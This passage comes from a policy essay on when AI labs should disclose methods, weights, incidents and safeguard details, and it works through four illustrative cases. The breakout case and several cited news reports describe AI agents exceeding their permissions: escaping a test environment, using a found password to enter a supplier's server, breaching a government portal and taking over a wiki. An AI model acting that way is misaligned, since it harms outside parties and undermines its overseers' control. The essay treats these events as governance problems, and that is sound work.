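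Cotra acknowledges that Plan A would require governments to force the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Bostrom's warning about late openness also applies, because sharing methods narrows the gap between competitors. Plan A's limits on how fast anyone may advance are meant to address this. If the limits failed after everyone had seen the methods, the race could be closer than before.

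A secret project outside the agreed data centres could use the published methods as well. The AI Futures Project considers two variants that would reveal less, and has made what it calls very rough guesses of how many algorithmic advances would leak under each:

| Variant | Who sees the research | Share of advances that leak | Can the public examine the safety evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | about 67% | Yes |
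| Filtered transparency | Researchers and American and Chinese auditors; the public gets redacted reports | about 47% | Partly |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the site or send information out | about 14% | No |

Some advances would stay secret even under the first option, because they consist of datasets too large to send through the narrow connection. The strictest option requires people to live at the site, since a researcher can memorise a method and carry it home. Even a report could contain hidden information, so the auditors could tell the public very little, and everyone outside would have to trust them.

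The AI Futures Project prefers total transparency because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. Someone who thinks a secret project could soon overtake the regulated ones should prefer a stricter variant. The group also says that if labs had to publish everything, they might avoid safety experiments that could make their models look bad.

### When inspection helps an attacker

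Arms control has long faced the same difficulty. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an agreement needs enough inspection to catch cheating, but not so much that it endangers the country being inspected. When no level of inspection meets both conditions, the countries keep arming even though both would be better off with an agreement. After the Gulf War of 1991, for example, inspectors needed access to sensitive sites to confirm that Iraq had given up its banned weapons, but that access could also have helped the United States attack the Iraqi government.

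Plan A could run into this problem even if all the methods were public. Chinese inspectors would have to know what the chips in an American data centre were doing to confirm that it was not training a forbidden model, and American inspectors would need the same information about data centres in China. Inspectors might also learn where the power supply enters, who works there and how the guards operate. Each side could use that knowledge to steal the other's model weights or sabotage its data centres.

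A lab takes a smaller risk of this kind when it lets in an outside evaluator. METR could test Anthropic's monitoring properly only because Anthropic let a METR researcher look for ways to defeat it, and a list of those ways would be useful to a thief. The lab can limit the danger by fixing the weaknesses before anyone publishes them. Rival states inspecting each other can't rely on that remedy, because the inspectors work for the possible attacker.

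Technical methods may ease the trade-off. In the double-blind test of Gemini, AVERI got its answers without seeing the weights. A similar system might let inspectors confirm that a data centre ran only approved programs without showing them anything else. But Google cooperated in that test and AVERI still had to trust it in part, so the result is only weak evidence that such a system would catch a government trying to cheat.

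## Four disclosure decisions worked through

The stage of AI development, the likely attackers, the lab's aims and the law all affect a disclosure decision, and they can favour different answers. Each example below starts with a set of facts and then changes them one at a time. The labs, dates and quantities are illustrative unless they come from a named source, and Commey's values are illustrative too.

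### A cheaper training method

A lab that mainly wants to lower the risk of catastrophe finds a training method that halves the computing power a model needs. No law requires the lab to publish the method. Advanced AI is eight years away, and rivals would find the method within 18 months.

The lab should publish a paper and working code for everyone. It could first use the method in its own products for six months, since the delay would do other researchers little harm. Its rivals will have the method long before a narrow lead could force anyone to skip safety work.

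This case differs from the last only in its stage, because the lab's models already do much of the work on their successor. Anthropic may be approaching this point. According to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*, the company says Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, meaning that Claude takes a task from a general instruction to a finished result while a person mainly reviews the work.

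Suppose the lab is two months ahead of its nearest rival and needs six months to test its controls. Halving the computing power needed is worth about eight months of progress at the field's past pace, so keeping the method secret gives the lab a lead of about ten months, which is enough time for the tests. Publishing would leave it with only two months, so it should keep the method secret. If AI has sped up research so much that rivals need only three months to make the same progress, secrecy gives a lead of five months. That still helps, but it is a month too short, so the lab would also need another way to gain time, such as an agreement with its rival.

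The lab should confidentially tell its regulator and a third-party evaluator that its training has become twice as efficient. They need to know because a more capable model could now stay below the threshold in the state laws. Outsiders may otherwise see little of this stage. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal.

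The other conditions matter less here. If a foreign state has stolen the method but the nearest rivals still lack it, the lab should keep it secret from those rivals. A lab that fears concentrated power more than a close race might publish even at the late stage, but this could concentrate power further. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many efficiency gains depend on scale, so developers with the most computing power benefit most. The lab should check whether the method works on small models before assuming that small groups could use it. A law requiring every leading lab to publish its methods could reverse the decision, because the lab would get its rivals' methods in return.

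One objection is that secrecy may not preserve the lead. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to more computing power, so a rival with more chips could overtake the lab anyway. But it also found that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the computing power they need to reach a given capability, while shared methods had improved efficiency only 7.5-fold over time. Private methods can therefore be valuable, though the 61-fold figure is the widest gap between developers, not the value of any one method.

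A stronger objection is that the lab might use the extra months to build a more powerful model instead of testing its controls. The lab could commit to the six months of tests and let an evaluator report publicly whether it ran them. Without such a commitment, outsiders have little reason to believe the secrecy serves safety.

### The weights of a model that finds software flaws

Another lab has a model that finds serious software flaws far better than any model on the market. The lab plans to give the model to selected defenders for three months and then publish the weights.

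Commey's window formula gives the chance that a typical selected defender deploys protection in time. With μ = 2.5 and an adversary's rate of 0.95 a year, that chance is about 42%. The adversary finds a substitute first about 16% of the time, and in the remaining 42% the window closes before either finishes. If the adversary's rate is 4 a year, the defender finishes first 31% of the time, the adversary finishes first 49% of the time, and neither finishes in the other 20%.

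Against the slower adversary, the defenders mostly run out of time, so a longer window would help. Against the faster one, they would succeed only 38% of the time even with an unlimited window. Doubling their speed would raise their chance of success within three months from 31% to 50%, so the lab should pay for help with patching.

The percentages leave out opportunists, as well as failed patches, leaks and unselected defenders. Opportunists may gain the most when the lab publishes the weights. The percentages also don't measure harm, so they don't show that a defender who installs a fix a week after the adversary gets a substitute may still prevent most of the damage. They also leave out the chance that a rival's public release gives everyone a substitute on the same day.

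The lab should therefore give maintainers and operators of critical systems access to the model now, and publish a general account of what it can do. A large lab in California would probably have to publish its risk summaries at this point anyway. After three months, the lab should publish the weights only if defenders have made enough progress. Commey suggests tying the waiting period to milestones such as tested patches, protection for open-source components that other software relies on, and support for organisations that can't install fixes on their own. The lab should also publish how many flaws the defenders have reported and fixed.

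If a rival releases an equally capable open-weight model, the lab should instead publish its own weights with safeguards, because opportunists can then use the rival's model.

The answer is less clear if only a hostile state has a substitute. Withholding the weights no longer limits the state, but it still keeps them from petty criminals. With Commey's baseline values, publishing safeguarded weights would add 0.26 a year in benefits such as privacy and competition, and 0.21 a year in harm from opportunistic misuse. Nobody can recall published weights, so publishing would also bring a one-off loss of 0.38, equivalent to 0.13 a year at Commey's discount rate. Publishing is worthwhile if better defence is worth more than 0.08 a year (0.21 + 0.13 − 0.26). If opportunistic misuse did twice as much harm, better defence would have to be worth more than 0.29 a year. The risk from petty criminals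 could therefore determine whether the lab should publish, even if it originally withheld the weights because of a state.

The company's aims could bias its judgement towards either restricting a model or releasing it. Commey points out that a lab selling access keeps its revenue while it restricts a model, whether or not the restriction protects anyone. A company that profits from wide adoption may release too early, because the harm from misuse falls on other people.

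The first kind of company could use milestones as an excuse never to publish, and defenders outside the programme would meanwhile go without the model. The lab could reduce this problem by setting a date for an outside evaluator to review the evidence and publish a recommendation.

### An internal model that exceeded its permissions

On a Monday, a lab discovers that a model it uses internally broke out of a test environment nine days earlier. The model found a password, entered a supplier's server and copied some files. Nobody was harmed. The lab has stopped the model but hasn't yet repaired its controls.

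The lab should tell the supplier the same day what the model reached and when. Within three days, it should tell the government, its evaluator and other labs how the model got out. Within a week, it should publish a short statement that gives the date of the event, the date of discovery and the kind of system involved. The full technical account can wait until the lab has repaired its controls, but for no more than six weeks.

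American guidance supports this approach. On 16 October 2026, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. Under the practices, labs should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, and share timelines and transcripts with the people responding. Labs should also tell the public where appropriate, as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

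The law requires much less. Fischer and Presta (2026) find in *AI Goes Off Script* that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition of a reportable incident in the California, New York or Illinois laws. It remains unclear whether the EU's AI Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI did report it to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

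Labs have often disclosed incidents more slowly than this lab should. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's tests, and told them only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

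If an outsider had caused the breach, for example by hiding instructions on a web page the model read, the lab should delay its public statement until it had blocked that method. The attacker could learn from an early statement that the trick worked, and others might copy it. The lab should still tell the supplier the same day. If the breach put someone's life at imminent risk, state law would require the lab to report it to the authorities within 24 hours. If the model also helps to build its successor, the lab has to check whether the model tampered with that work and tell its evaluator what it finds.

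The company's aims could reverse the decision. A lab that cared mainly about sales might tell nobody, since the supplier may never notice. Aims matter because labs have so much discretion over what they disclose. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) recounts a Reuters report that OpenAI knew its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki but chose not to disclose the episode. OpenAI said it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the episode doesn't fit neatly into the European reporting categories either.

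The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) describes a reporting process that OpenAI introduced in September, in which the company's safety teams investigate incidents before deciding whether to make them public. A firmer rule would be to disclose every incident in which a model enters an outsider's system without permission, because that would leave the lab less to decide when it is most tempted to stay silent.

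*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) raises the best objection to detailed reports, that they become more sensitive as they become more useful. A candid account of what engineers knew, and when, helps other labs prevent an accident, but it also helps someone suing the company. Lawyers may therefore tell staff to write less down. Legislators could keep voluntary reports of near-misses out of court, since nobody has suffered a loss. Protecting reports of actual breaches would be harder to justify, because the supplier might need the report to prove its claim.

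### The safeguards on a public product

A lab sells a chatbot with a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. Business customers want a detailed description of the filter, and the lab knows of one way to bypass it but hasn't fixed the problem.

The lab should publish what the filter covers, how often it fails in tests, how often it refuses legitimate requests and who tested it. It can also describe in full how it trains the model to behave well, following Charnock and colleagues' distinction between alignment practices and safeguards. It should give the filter's exact rules and the known weakness only to vetted testers and, if the regulator can keep them confidential, to officials. After fixing the weakness, the lab can publish an account of it.

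Suppose people make 10,000 dangerous requests a month and 1% get past the filter. If the lab shares the details with nobody and fixes nothing, 1,200 succeed in a year. If it publishes everything, 3% succeed until outside researchers help the lab cut the rate to 0.5%. The year's total is 1,100 if that takes two months, slightly better than secrecy, and 1,600 if it takes four. If the lab shares the details only with vetted testers, getting to 0.5% might also take four months, but the rate would stay at 1% until then, for a total of 800.

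Faster repair could therefore make full publication better than complete secrecy, though sharing with vetted testers is still the best of the three in this example. If the testers needed ten months, full publication with a two-month repair would be better, because both totals would be 1,100 and customers would learn more from publication. But the calculation treats every successful request as equally harmful, and one that helped a competent terrorist could do more harm than all the rest.

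The answer also changes if the safeguard doesn't depend on secrecy. A lab that protects stored conversations with standard encryption can publish the whole design and withhold only the keys. Against a well-funded state, as at Natanz, secrecy about the filter would probably offer little protection. If the same filter also monitors models inside the lab, the models may be adversaries. The federal practices advise labs to treat the outputs they monitor as possible attacks on the monitor. A lab that follows this advice should also keep detailed descriptions of the filter away from its agents.

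A company that wants to impress cautious customers has a reason to publish more test results, but not the filter's rules. California's law does little to change this, because a lab can redact details of its safeguards for security reasons.

Customers could reasonably object that the lab chooses the testers and can call an embarrassing failure a security secret. The lab could answer part of this objection by publishing the number of known weaknesses and how long each has gone unfixed. If one has gone unfixed for eight months, customers can see that the lab is slow without learning how to exploit the weakness.

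### When two conditions conflict

California requires large labs to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but a hostile government could use some of that information. Suppose a lab is improving security at its data centres, and one server room won't have the new controls until March. An intelligence service that knew this would try to get in before then. The lab can't claim that all its weights already have the stronger protection, because the law forbids materially misleading statements.

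The lab can tell an evaluator more than it tells the public. In its public framework, it would name the security level it is working towards, admit that it hasn't reached that level everywhere, and say that it has removed some details for security. It would tell an evaluator with secure premises which room is affected and when the work will finish, and it would publish the missing dates in April. The state would learn little that it didn't already assume, and the lab would not mislead the public about its security. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a public document written for specific regulatory obligations, and it also covers security risk management, so one public document can serve both purposes at a general level.

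This solution works only if the law allows redactions and the evaluator keeps the secret. If either condition failed, the lab could still avoid most of the danger by moving its best model out of that room until March.

Reporting an incident can also conflict with keeping a commercial or strategic secret. Suppose the model entered the supplier's server because the secret training method had rewarded it for finishing tasks by any means. Explaining the cause could reveal the method and shorten the lab's lead at the late stage. But rivals that don't use the method can't have a fault that only this method causes. The lab could publish the behaviour and a test for it, and give the full explanation to an evaluator that also works with its rivals. If the lab had agreed in advance, the evaluator could warn any rival that later adopted the same method.

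The answers to the four decisions, with all inputs illustrative, are:

| Decision | What to disclose, to whom and when | Condition that matters most | Change that reverses the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper training method | Years before advanced AI: paper and code to everyone within six months | Stage of development | The lab is using AI to build its successor: keep the method secret and tell the regulator and an evaluator about the gain |
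| Weights of a model that finds flaws | Access for selected defenders now; weights after three months only if they meet milestones | Who might exploit it, especially opportunists | An equally capable open-weight model appears: publish safeguarded weights |
| Internal model that exceeded its permissions | Supplier the same day; government, evaluator and other labs within three days; short public statement within a week; full account within six weeks | The company's aims, because the law seldom requires a report | The lab puts sales first and no law applies: it stays silent |
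| Safeguards on a public product | Coverage and failure rates to everyone now; exact rules to vetted testers; weaknesses to everyone after repair | Who might exploit the details before a repair | The safeguard works even if attackers know its design: publish the design |
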